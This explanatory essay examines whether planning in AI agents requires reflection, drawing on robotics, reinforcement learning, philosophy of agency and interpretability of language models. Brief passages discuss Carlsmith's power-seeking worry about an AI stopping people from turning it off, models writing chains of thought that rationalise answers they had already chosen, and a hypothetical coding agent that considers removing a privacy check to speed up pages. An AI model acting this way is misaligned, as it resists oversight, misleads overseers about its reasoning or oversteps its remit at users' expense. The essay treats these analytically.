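# Does Planning in Autonomous AI Agents Require Explicit Reflection?

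## What do planning, reflection and autonomy mean here?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, in the physical world or in other software, with some independence from the people who gave it the goal. Some agents are robots. Many newer ones operate web browsers, write code or run experiments using language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* mentions perception, action, goals, tools and a degree of autonomy, but not reflection. Engineers' accounts often include reflection. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) defines planning as selecting a series of actions, and reflection as a loop in which the agent evaluates what it has done and revises its behaviour. Whether an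 agent that plans must also reflect depends on what the two words mean, and each has several meanings.

### A robot at a closed road

Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022) explains that the company, which runs delivery robots, maps its delivery areas in advance so that the robots have a record of which routes they can use. A computer can store such a map as a graph, a network of points joined by links, with a weight on each link such as the driving time in seconds. If a robot using such a graph finds a road closed halfway to the customer, it can mark the link as impassable and search the graph again. *Situationally-aware Path Planning Exploiting 3D Scene Graphs* (2025) describes robot software that does this at a closed doorway by giving the blocked link an infinite weight and repeating the search, so that no route through the door can have the lowest total weight.

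A harder version of the problem arises when the obstacle might move. Sahak, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, tested a robot that met people, chairs, bins and tubes on its routes through a university atrium. For each type of obstacle the robot learns a survival curve S, where S(t) is the probability that the obstacle is still there after t seconds. At a blocked link it then computes, for each possible waiting time W, how long it should expect to take to reach its destination:

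J(W) = ∫₀ᵂ A_clear(c) dF(c) + S(W) × A_avoid(W)

Here F is 1 − S, A_clear(c) is the time to the destination if the way clears after c seconds, and A_avoid(W) is the time if the robot gives up after W seconds and takes another route. Both times come from searches of the map and include the waiting. The robot picks the W with the lowest J. Suppose the direct route takes 60 seconds and the detour 150. If a person has an 80 per cent chance of moving within ten seconds, waiting ten seconds gives an expected time of at most 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 160 = 88 seconds, so waiting is worthwhile. For a chair with a 5 per cent chance of moving, the same calculation gives about 155 seconds, so the robot does better to take the detour immediately.

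The robot worked out what different courses of action would lead to and chose between them. What kind of reflection, if any, did it need?

### Planning

Planning here means choosing present actions by using some model of the world to work out where sequences of actions would lead. A robot that swerves because its sensors register something ahead is reacting, since the current reading determines its next movement. Sahak and colleagues distinguish this local avoidance from choosing between routes. Following a sensible fixed rule, such as "wait for people, go round everything else", is also reacting. In Sahak and colleagues' simulations, a robot with that rule averaged about 211 seconds a trip, compared with 186 for a robot using a version of their planner that kept no memory of earlier blockages.

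Prediction alone is not planning. A weather forecast, for example, uses a model but doesn't choose any actions. A system is also not necessarily planning just because an observer can predict what it will do. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its later outputs are easy to predict, but the task doesn't require planning.

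A system can also have a goal and no plan. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a sponge larva that swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. They count it as a modest sort of agent but say it cannot plan. A goal is part of planning only when the system uses it to help select the steps that lead to it.

"Planning" has two main uses, and arguments about reflection sometimes switch between them. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, planning is any computation that takes a model of the environment and produces or improves a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. Searching a map counts, and so does trial and error inside a simulation. Philosophers of action often use the word for a commitment that organises what the agent does later. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman,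 1984) describes settling in advance on plans that guide later conduct and coordinate it over time. It distinguishes having a plan, which is a state of the agent, from the plan itself, which is an abstract structure that several people could share. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applies the idea to AI agents, whose plans limit how much further reasoning they have to do.

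Everyday planning usually involves both working out consequences and committing to a plan. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution* gives the example of a driver who sees a sign for a roundabout, simulates the possible manoeuvres, chooses the fifth exit, and must remember that choice until reaching the roundabout. But either can occur without the other. A robot that searches its map afresh at every corner works out consequences without committing to a plan, while one that follows a route loaded by a dispatcher that morning keeps to a plan it did not work out. The doorway software falls somewhere between the two. When it searches again, it lowers the weights of links on the part of the route it had already planned, which favours keeping as much of the old plan as possible. An argument that committed planners must reflect could therefore be sound without applying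 to a robot that only searches.

### Four senses of reflection

The term "explicit reflection" covers verbal reasoning, self-representation, metareasoning and evaluation of motives. The delivery robot needs none of them, and small changes to its design would add any one of them without obviously adding the others.

Verbal reasoning is thinking in words, either as inner speech or as text a model writes. The search that reroutes the robot is arithmetic on a graph. Sahak and colleagues' robot labels obstacles as, for example, "person" or "chair", but a label only determines which survival curve the robot uses. An engineer could add verbal reasoning by having a language model write "the bridge is shut and the way past the station is shorter" before each turn. That text would be about roads and would not describe the robot, assess its thinking or question the errand.

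Self-representation is an internal state that represents the agent itself. A stored position or battery reading does not count, because it records only where the robot is or what it can do. Chai and Railton include the representation of a system's "own state" among the basic capacities of agents, and a battery gauge would meet that looser description. A robot would meet the stricter one if it kept an entry for every machine in its fleet, treated one entry as itself, and predicted its own movements from that entry just as it predicted the others'. The entries and predictions could all be numerical, and the robot would not have to be conscious. Chai and Railton argue that neural networks can in principle acquire models of themselves, and use them to perform some of the functions of self-reflection, while remaining well short of full self-consciousness.

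Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) distinguishes the question "what should I do?" from "how should I decide what to do?" and sets out the standard theory. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the decision, minus the value of the resources it uses. The agent stops computing and acts when no further computation has positive value. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the example of a Mars rover that loses time by deliberating as a sandstorm approaches. The paper also notes a regress, since deciding how long to deliberate takes time too.

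When the robot in the atrium decides how long to wait behind a chair, it is choosing an action. It would be metareasoning only if it also worked out how long to keep searching its map. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) lists that decision, when to stop planning and start moving, among the uses of metareasoning in robotics. A short numerical routine can make it without using language or representing the robot itself.

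Evaluation of motives means asking whether one should have, or act on, the goals and desires one has. The delivery robot minimises its travel time without assessing whether it should deliver the groceries. Its makers could add a component that scores each order against a set of standards and rejects those that fail, again without using words or checking the route search. This separation is the least clear, because a philosopher might object that such a component only screens orders, and that evaluating a motive involves recognising it as one's own, which would require self-representation. Even if so, self-representation would not depend on evaluating motives, and neither capacity would become part of finding a route.

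### Self-review in agent software

When engineers say that an agent "reflects", they usually mean that a language model writes a critique of its own work and then revises that work. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes two versions. Self-Refine has the model generate, criticise and revise an output before committing to it. Reflexion stores written critiques of failed attempts and feeds them into the next attempt. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) adds that the feedback may come from the model itself or from the environment.

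Self-review of this kind is verbal reasoning. It is also metareasoning when the model critiques how it reasoned, but less clearly so when it critiques only a faulty result. It is harder to tell from the text whether self-review involves self-representation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample note that begins "I failed because I modified the wrong function", but the word "I" does not establish that any internal state represents the agent.

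A review of an agent's work can be thorough without representing the reviewer as the agent under review. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes the Station, an environment in which AI agents carry out research. Every 50 ticks of the Station's clock, each agent must perform a "meta-reflection" that lasts three turns. For those turns the software replaces the agent's model with GPT-5.5, and the prompt describes that model as an external human researcher reviewing somebody else's work.

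Other software uses much less language. The "self-reflection module" in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) consists largely of fixed rules, which check that a proposed action is valid, repair small mismatches and track actions that the agent repeats without effect. The module calls a separate critic only when those signals cross a threshold, and the critic must return a short list of actions. So a component's name is a poor guide to which sense of reflection it involves. Fluent self-criticism is also an unreliable guide. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) distinguishes giving a plausible account of past behaviour from accurately identifying what changed in one's decisions. Self-review also mostly concerns how well the work serves a goal, so it seldom involves evaluating motives.

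### Two senses of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. A robot that crosses town with nobody steering it has a good deal of this operational autonomy. Philosophers more often use the word to mean self-government, which is being directed by aims that one endorses as one's own. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the operational kind weak autonomy, in which the agent chooses the means to goals that come from outside, and reserves strong autonomy for agents that can define their own goals and values. The University of Queensland makes the same distinction in its account of autonomous technology, where designers and operators set the goals and the rules of conduct.

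A climber who chooses a mountain for her own reasons but follows a guide's instructions at every foothold governs herself, yet has little operational autonomy. The delivery robot has operational autonomy but does not govern itself. Planning is also only loosely related to operational autonomy. A motion-sensitive light can work unattended for years without planning anything. A coding agent may plan at length even if a person must approve each step.

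The difference matters because one account of self-government includes something close to reflection. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) summarises this account, which philosophers call procedural autonomy, as the view that someone is autonomous when they act on the desire they want to have. This is close to evaluating one's motives. In this sense of "autonomous", it is true more or less by definition that autonomous agents must reflect, but nothing about planning follows from that.

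### How language models produce text

Much of the evidence about planning without words comes from language models. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens enter a stack of layers, and each layer turns one set of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run, from input to output, is called a forward pass.

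A model has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass allows only a limited number of successive steps. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, eases this limit. Each written token becomes input to later passes, so the model can build on results it has already written down.

A plan can therefore be represented in a model's output or in its hidden activations. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of planning explicit and the second implicit. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the term latent planning for the hidden kind. For example, a model that writes "first book the train, then the hotel" has stated its plan explicitly. Planning is implicit when the model writes "an" because its activations already represent a coming noun that begins with a vowel, and a reader can't see that plan in the output.

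Hanna and Ameisen count a case as latent planning only if a model's representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words that lead up to it. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the example fails the second condition. Researchers test for both effects by altering the model's activations and watching how the text changes.

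A written chain of thought also does not prove that a model planned in words, and a model that writes none may still have planned. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models, nudged toward a wrong answer, often wrote chains of thought that rationalised it. The choice was apparently already present in the models' activations before they wrote the reasoning. Latent planning, where it occurs, is planning without verbal reasoning, but the model may or may not represent itself, assess its own reasoning or evaluate its motives as it plans.

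### What "requires" could mean

People who say that planning requires reflection may mean that reflection is part of planning by definition, as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. A single clear case of planning without reflection would refute them, and the delivery robot looks like one. They can answer that the robot does not really plan, but then the dispute is about how to define planning. A definition can settle the question without anyone noticing. Chai and Railton list "planning and self-monitoring" as one capacity, although their description of it mentions only forming and carrying out sequences of actions, and they reserve self-reflection for more sophisticated agents.

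A different claim is that some agents cannot in practice plan without reflection, at least on problems above some level of difficulty. The robot example does little to test this claim, because a map search can run for as many steps as the problem needs. For language models, Kambhampati and colleagues, whom Maar and colleagues quote, make a serious argument that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues accept that the argument bears on implicit planning, but reply that models could still manage simpler, heuristic kinds, much as people with limited planning ability still plan ahead as they speak. How much models can plan this way has to be measured, and may vary between models.

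The weakest claim is that reflection makes planning better. Evidence for it tends to count against the claim that planning requires reflection, since an agent whose plans improve with reflection could already plan, less well, without it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that Reflexion reached 91 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, against a baseline of 67 per cent. The gap between the scores does not show how much Reflexion's written lessons contributed, because the loop also includes an evaluator and further attempts. Success at writing short programs is also, at best, an indirect measure of planning.

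## Which definitions of agency require reflection?

Most standard definitions of an agent mention perception, goals and often planning, but not reflection. This suggests that planning does not involve reflection by definition. Where reflection appears, it usually distinguishes a more demanding kind of agent from the ordinary kind. The main exception is a view in philosophy that reserves the word "agent" for beings that deliberate about their own goals. An argument that relies on the word "autonomous" seems to extend that standard to software.

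### Definitions from computer science

The broadest definition in common use comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, first published in 1995. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, such as motors. A pocket calculator would qualify, though Russell and Norvig add that calling it an agent would hardly help anyone understand it. They treat the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

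Only some agent designs involve planning. A simple reflex agent follows rules, for example braking when the car in front brakes. A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of things it cannot currently see, but still picks its actions by rule. A goal-based agent uses its model to predict what will happen if it takes a given action, and it needs search or planning when the goal is many steps away. A utility-based agent does the same but uses a finer measure of how good each outcome would be. None of these designs has to reason in words, represent itself, assess its own reasoning or evaluate its motives.

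Russell and Norvig's learning agent comes closer. One component, the critic, gives feedback on how well the agent is doing, and another uses it to change the agent's future behaviour. But the critic applies a fixed performance standard, which the agent must not adjust to suit its own behaviour, whereas evaluating motives would mean questioning that standard. An automated taxi that gets no tips after rough rides can learn to drive more smoothly, but it never considers whether tips are worth pursuing.

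*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems on four scales instead of setting a single threshold for agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how far the system can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. The fourth scale, goal complexity, covers planning, because a system rates higher as it becomes able to break a goal into subgoals and order them, but reflection has no scale of its own.

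Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also collect seven definitions of AI agents that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. Three mention planning, and only one mentions reflecting. Park and colleagues' definition, the one that mentions it, describes simulated characters that wake up, cook breakfast, and reflect on past days as they plan the next. The characters are meant to behave like believable human beings, who reflect, so the definition gives no reason to expect a warehouse robot to reflect.

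*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as software that can create "context-specific plans" in environments where it cannot be certain what will happen. Planning is the defining feature, and this definition does not mention reflection either.

Chai and Railton list seven capacities:

1. representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it
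2. having goals and directing resources toward them
3. assigning expected values to possible behaviours
4. selecting and starting a behaviour
5. planning and self-monitoring
6. learning from mismatches between expectation and outcome
7. autonomy, which means exercising the other six more or less without outside control

Each capacity comes in degrees, and an agent can lack some of them, as the sponge larva lacks planning. Chai and Railton's discussion of a household robot suggests that the fifth capacity requires less than the metareasoning its title could imply. The robot has to chain its acts together and monitor them for progress, for example by checking that the fridge door has opened. This check involves no judgement about the robot's reasoning. Chai and Railton reserve self-reflection for more sophisticated agents and list it separately, with episodic memory, theory of mind and regulating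 oneself by norms.

### Agentic planning

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the worry that AI systems might seek power because power is useful for almost any objective. This worry applies mainly to systems that plan, so the report defines "agentic planning" as pursuing objectives by making and carrying out plans, relying on models of the world. More precisely, the system selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by its criteria, using a model of what those actions would cause, or does something close enough to support the same predictions about its behaviour.

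Carlsmith's definition does not require reflection, though its central examples are human activities in which people sometimes reflect, such as planning and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco. Nor does it require an explicit formula for the objective, objectives that stay constant, or a system that can modify itself. Plans may be about the outside world or about how the system should distribute its own computing effort, so the definition allows metareasoning without requiring it.

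Carlsmith treats "strategic awareness" as a property separate from planning. A system has it when it could use its models to answer questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Answering that seems to require some representation of the system itself. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, lacks this awareness because it models only the board, but Carlsmith still counts it as a planner. Some other accounts of goal-directedness in the debate about AI risk list self-awareness and planning as separate traits that come in degrees. A system trained on impersonal data might then have a detailed model of the world that doesn't include itself, although how well it could plan its own actions is a separate question.

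### Agents with beliefs and desires

Philosophers more often define agents by their mental states. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, describes an intentional agent as something that can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. List's definitions of these states are undemanding. A belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. A delivery robot's map could arguably count as a belief, and its destination as a desire. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that a robot can cross a room without beliefs like a human's, which is compatible with List's view because List does not require beliefs to resemble human ones.

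List holds that free will requires intentional agency, alternative courses of action, and intentional states that make the difference to what the agent does. On his account, explaining an action by the agent's goals assumes that the agent somehow evaluated its options, but the evaluation can be either slow and deliberate or fast and instinctive. So even free will, as List understands it, does not require reflection. If an instinctive choice is enough, it does not require planning either.

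*Before the Choice* (2026), which studies how language models represent future outcomes, treats this ability as only loosely connected to agency. Representing an action's consequences may support means-end reasoning, but some goal-directed responses don't require it, and a system that has it may still lack much of what people associate with intentional agency.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels of agency, because each might give a system interests that matter morally. An intentional agent sets and pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also reflect on those attitudes and endorse or reject them. A rational agent can further assess whether they are justified. Planning belongs to the first level and introspection to the second, so an agent can plan without being able to evaluate its motives.

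A planner that commits to a course of action must keep track of its commitments. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that a system with limited powers of reflection may still do this, by preserving and using a coherent history of its actions and commitments. A coding agent that reads its own log before resuming work would be a modest example.

### The view that AI systems are not agents

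Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports a much stricter standard from philosophy, where an agent has intentions and goals that it determined for itself and deliberated about before acting. According to Spiegel, philosophers hold that AI systems lack agency until they can deliberate on and evaluate goals of their own, because their goals come from outside. This definition makes the evaluation of motives part of agency.

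Philosophers commonly explain an action by the agent's mental states. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that AI agents lack fundamental features of genuine agency, because AI systems are not known to have mental states of the kind those philosophers had in mind. But they define AI agents by the plans these systems make, so they evidently think a system can plan whether or not its agency is genuine.

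One reply is that the strict standard applies to moral responsibility, not to agency. Spiegel draws it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that one can treat a computer as an "intentional system", something with purposes, without treating it as a moral agent. Infants and complex animals are in a similar position. A toddler who drags a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits appears to be planning, though nobody expects the toddler to justify the goal. List also separates agency from responsibility, arguing that moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought, which other animals largely lack.

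Philosophers disagree about whether deliberation is necessary for action itself, apart from any question of blame. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise three positions. On the first, a person acts when they reach for a cup because they want coffee and believe the cup contains some. The second allows for action without prior intention, as when a person hears music and jumps up to dance. The third, associated with Harry Frankfurt, emphasises the human ability to examine one's own desires, such as wondering why one eats under stress. Only the third gives reflection a central role, and it does so to distinguish human agency from that of a dog that simply eats when hungry.

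The strict definition would also not change whether a system plans. Even if the robot at the closed road is not an agent, it has still compared the routes and taken the one with the shortest expected time.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a coding agent

| Account | Where planning comes in | Where reflection comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Goal-based and utility-based designs | Not required |
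| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Part of goal complexity | Not on any of the four scales |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The defining ability of an AI agent | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Chai and Railton | Fifth of seven capacities, paired with self-monitoring | A capacity of more sophisticated agents |
| Carlsmith | The property being defined | Not required, though plans may concern the system's own computation |
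| List | Not required, since options can be evaluated by instinct | Not required for intentional agency or free will |
| Long and colleagues | Intentional agency, the first level | Reflective and rational agency, the second and third levels |
| Strict view reported by Spiegel | Not specified | Required, as deliberation about self-determined goals |

The accounts disagree most about the simplest device, the thermostat. Russell, Norvig and Roli's textbook-based slides, *Intelligent agents*, list thermostats among agents, along with humans and robots. Long and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only in a broad sense. Carlsmith says it does not plan, because it does nothing close to using a model of the world to pursue an outcome. List argues that we attribute more to a thermostat than it plausibly has if we say it turns on the heating because it "believes" the room is colder than it "desires".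 In List's view, a mechanical explanation works equally well and is simpler by some standards.

A chess program that looks several moves ahead plans. In Russell and Norvig's scheme it is a goal-based or utility-based agent, and Carlsmith's examples of agentic planners include AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the related program AlphaGo on scales from 0 to 5, giving it 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. List is more hesitant, because one can redescribe a simple chess computer as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next, with no mention of choice. List also notes the possible objection that if stating the rule requires the program's original objective, the redescription has not removed the goal. List and Carlsmith differ here on whether a planner must be an agent in the full sense,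 and neither appeals to reflection.

The nearest published profile for a coding agent is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, equipped with software tools. They rate it 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality, and 4 for goal complexity. Carlsmith's definition also requires an agentic planner to use its plan to select actions that promote its objectives, so a language model that only writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify. A coding agent that drafts a list of steps, edits the files and runs the tests looks much more like an agentic planner, although the list alone does not prove that it guided the edits.

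The coding agent is reflective in Long and colleagues' sense if it can accept or reject its own goals. Finding and fixing a bug in its code would not show that it can. On the strict view, it isn't an agent at all if a user chose the task and the system never deliberated about whether to adopt it.

### From autonomy to reflection

The strict view applies to AI systems more directly if they are already autonomous in the philosopher's sense. The argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

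1. An autonomous agent governs itself.
2. An agent that governs itself must reflect on its own goals.
3. AI agents are autonomous.
4. Therefore, AI agents must reflect on their own goals.

"Reflect" here means to evaluate one's motives. The argument is invalid because "autonomous" means self-government in the first premise and operational autonomy in the third. Spiegel connects the philosophers' meaning, self-government, with the Greek *nomos*, or law, and reports that some philosophers object to calling a self-driving car autonomous because this blurs autonomy with mere automatic movement.

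If the word has one meaning throughout, the argument no longer supports its conclusion. If it means operational autonomy, the third premise is true of many systems, but the first is false. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo driverless taxi 4 out of 5 for autonomy, even though it goes where the passenger tells it to. If the word means self-government, the first premise is true by definition and some philosophical accounts of autonomy support the second, but the third is weak. According to Chai and Railton, people still specify most of the goals of current AI agents, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans.

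Even a "fully autonomous" system, in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, can be working on a task that somebody else chose. They use the phrase for the highest of their five levels, at which a model creates and runs new code, and they illustrate that level with a line of code that takes a user's request as its input.

Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in yet another sense, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it has perceived. Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes inside to check before pulling it in. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will do so dozens of times. The wasp has plenty of operational autonomy because nobody directs it, but it has little autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense because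 it can't learn that its innate routine is failing. It could gain that ability without evaluating its motives.

The argument also does not show that planning requires reflection. That would take another premise, that every planner governs itself, and the chess program is a counterexample because it plans without governing itself.

A defender's best repair is to stop relying on the word "autonomous" and argue from the work that some agents will have to do. The top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity scale describes a system that can generate its own goals without a fixed limit and make sense of underspecified objectives. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to keep its website healthy for a year, and the agent discovers that it can make the pages load faster by removing a privacy check. Its instructions do not rank speed against privacy. The repaired argument would be:

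1. An agent working alone for a long time on a vague objective will sometimes face goals that conflict, with no instruction about which matters more.
2. To handle such conflicts well, it must compare the goals and be able to reject one.
3. Comparing and rejecting one's own goals is evaluation of motives.
4. Therefore, an agent that does this work well must evaluate its motives.

This argument doesn't depend on a change of meaning, and Chai and Railton's paper offers it some support. They observe that agents in nature revise their end goals as well as their subgoals, and that the more an agent's responses are wired in, the less it can adapt its goals to new circumstances. They also cite a principle from control theory that to regulate a process effectively, a regulator needs a model of the process and of its own power to affect it. A defender could argue that an agent whose choice of goals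 may do harm needs a model of how it chooses them.

The third premise is the most doubtful. The coding agent might settle the conflict between speed and privacy by estimating what the company would want, which means reasoning about somebody else's motives. It might also treat both as means to a fixed end, such as keeping customers, and choose whichever serves that end better, which would be ordinary planning. Evaluating its own motives becomes hard to avoid only if the agent's final ends conflict and nothing outside the agent decides between them. Even then, training could change the weight the agent gives to each end without the agent asking whether it ought to have those ends.

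The repaired argument is therefore strongest for agents that set their own final goals. Supporting it would require comparing how well such agents handle conflicts with and without evaluating their motives. The argument also does not apply to much of planning, even for the agent in the example, which could schedule a year of software updates before any conflict between speed and privacy arose.

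## What separates planning from trained habit?

A planner chooses an action by working out what it would lead to, whereas a system acting from habit repeats what has worked before. The two can produce the same behaviour until something changes. When roadworks close a street, the delivery robot can search its map again, while a commuter who drives by habit turns into the closed street as usual. This difference does not depend on reflection in any of its four senses. It is harder to tell whether a system is planning or acting from habit, especially when the system is a trained network that nobody designed to plan.

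### Model-based and model-free choice

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the planner's method model-based and the habitual method model-free. In both, the agent estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. The methods differ in how the agent makes this estimate.

A model-free agent learns its estimates from results. In the simplest version, it makes an adjustment after each try:

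new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (reward − old Q(s, a))

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α, the learning rate, sets how far one result moves the estimate. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* models people's choices with a fuller version of this rule, which also credits earlier actions for the result. The agent stores how much reward an action has brought, but not where the action leads.

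A model-based agent also learns P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. It can then calculate values by looking ahead:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

For each situation s′ that might follow, the agent adds the reward on arrival, r(s′), to the value Q(s′, a′) of the best action a′ available there. It multiplies the result by the probability of reaching s′, then sums over every possible s′. To look further ahead, it calculates each Q(s′, a′) in the same way.

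*Plans, Planning, and Intention* defines planning as this kind of simulation and uses the definition to criticise Bratman. On Bratman's account, an agent first forms an intention, which ends deliberation about the goal, and then plans the means. In the lookahead formula, a goal is worth only as much as the available means allow, so the agent chooses the goal and the means together.

### The two-step task

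Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that separates the two methods. A person first chooses between two actions, A and B. In the version that *Active inference and the two-step task* describes, A leads to situation X 70 per cent of the time and to situation Y 30 per cent of the time, and B does the reverse. In either situation, the person chooses again and may win a reward. The chances of winning drift over time, so there is always more to learn.

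Suppose every estimate starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The person picks A, lands in Y by chance, and wins. The value of the winning option in Y rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

A habitual learner gives the credit to A, whose value also rises to 0.75 while B's stays at 0.5, and so repeats A. A planner uses the transition probabilities:

- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

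The planner switches to B, even though A has just led to a win, because B is more likely to lead back to Y. If A had led to X as usual and the person had won there, both methods would have favoured A, so only the unusual transitions distinguish them.

Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed both model-based and model-free influences. Activity in the ventral striatum also showed both, although researchers had associated this brain region with model-free prediction errors. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to use a model, so these results do not show how well people can plan when it matters.

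Switching to B is also not conclusive evidence of planning. Someone who followed the fixed rule "after winning by an unusual route, switch" would make the same choice without looking ahead. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to change the task, for example by announcing that Y no longer held a reward. A planner could use that news immediately, but the fixed rule doesn't take it into account.

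### Programs with a built-in search

Some computer programs plan without words or any representation of themselves. One of the clearest cases is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play chess, Go and other games. It chooses actions by applying Monte Carlo tree search to a model of its environment (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*). The search builds a tree of possible continuations. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are, and the search returns more often to the moves that look best. In chess, MuZero then typically plays the move it examined most.

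MuZero's search tree contains numerical representations of game positions. MuZero has to track whose turn it is, but that is a fact about the game, and nothing in the search needs to represent MuZero itself. The search also includes no assessment of whether winning is worthwhile. Like the delivery robot, MuZero is a counterexample to the claim that planning by definition involves verbal reasoning or self-representation.

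MuZero's designers wrote its search procedure, but the program does the planning, because it compares continuations that none of them has considered. Similarly, a child who has learned long division can do sums that the teacher has never seen. But because engineers installed the search, MuZero does not show that planning can arise from training alone, as habits do. Experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban do show that it can.

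### Learned planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The best version has three layers, runs them three times for every move, and carries its internal state over to the next move. It had no built-in model of the game or search procedure, and learned from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels.

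Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, and looked for three signs: coping with unfamiliar layouts, learning from limited data, and improving with more time to think. Their agent, DRC, solved 99 per cent of the standard test levels, against 84 per cent for I2A, an agent built to simulate the future. When they trained DRC on only 10,000 levels, it did just 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones. Making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent.

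A rich enough set of habits might pass these tests, so Bush and colleagues examined the inside of a DRC network. They counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To look for plans, they used linear probes, which are simple statistical models that extract a piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and which way. Both probes were much more accurate with the network's activations than with the board layout alone. Drawn on the board, the predictions tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets.

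The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, much like bidirectional search. In some levels the network first represented a direct but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the experimenters held the player still for five steps, the plans they decoded became more accurate. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is the weakest part of the case because it rests largely on inspecting examples.

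The evidence that the plans guide behaviour is firmer. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long path. They then altered the activations so that the network represented squares on the short path as ones it would never use, and the first step of the long path as part of its plan. When they altered the last layer's activations, the network took the long path in 98.8 per cent of attempts with the player and 80.6 per cent with the box. Changes of similar size based on untrained probes succeeded in 27.8 per cent of attempts with the player and 4.1 per cent with the box.

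Interventions matter because a network may contain information it never uses. Hanna and Ameisen apply the same kind of test to language models, and *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to networks that drive cars. Editing a driving network's predictions about nearby vehicles often changed its own planned path, although the path sometimes stayed sensible when the predictions were poor.

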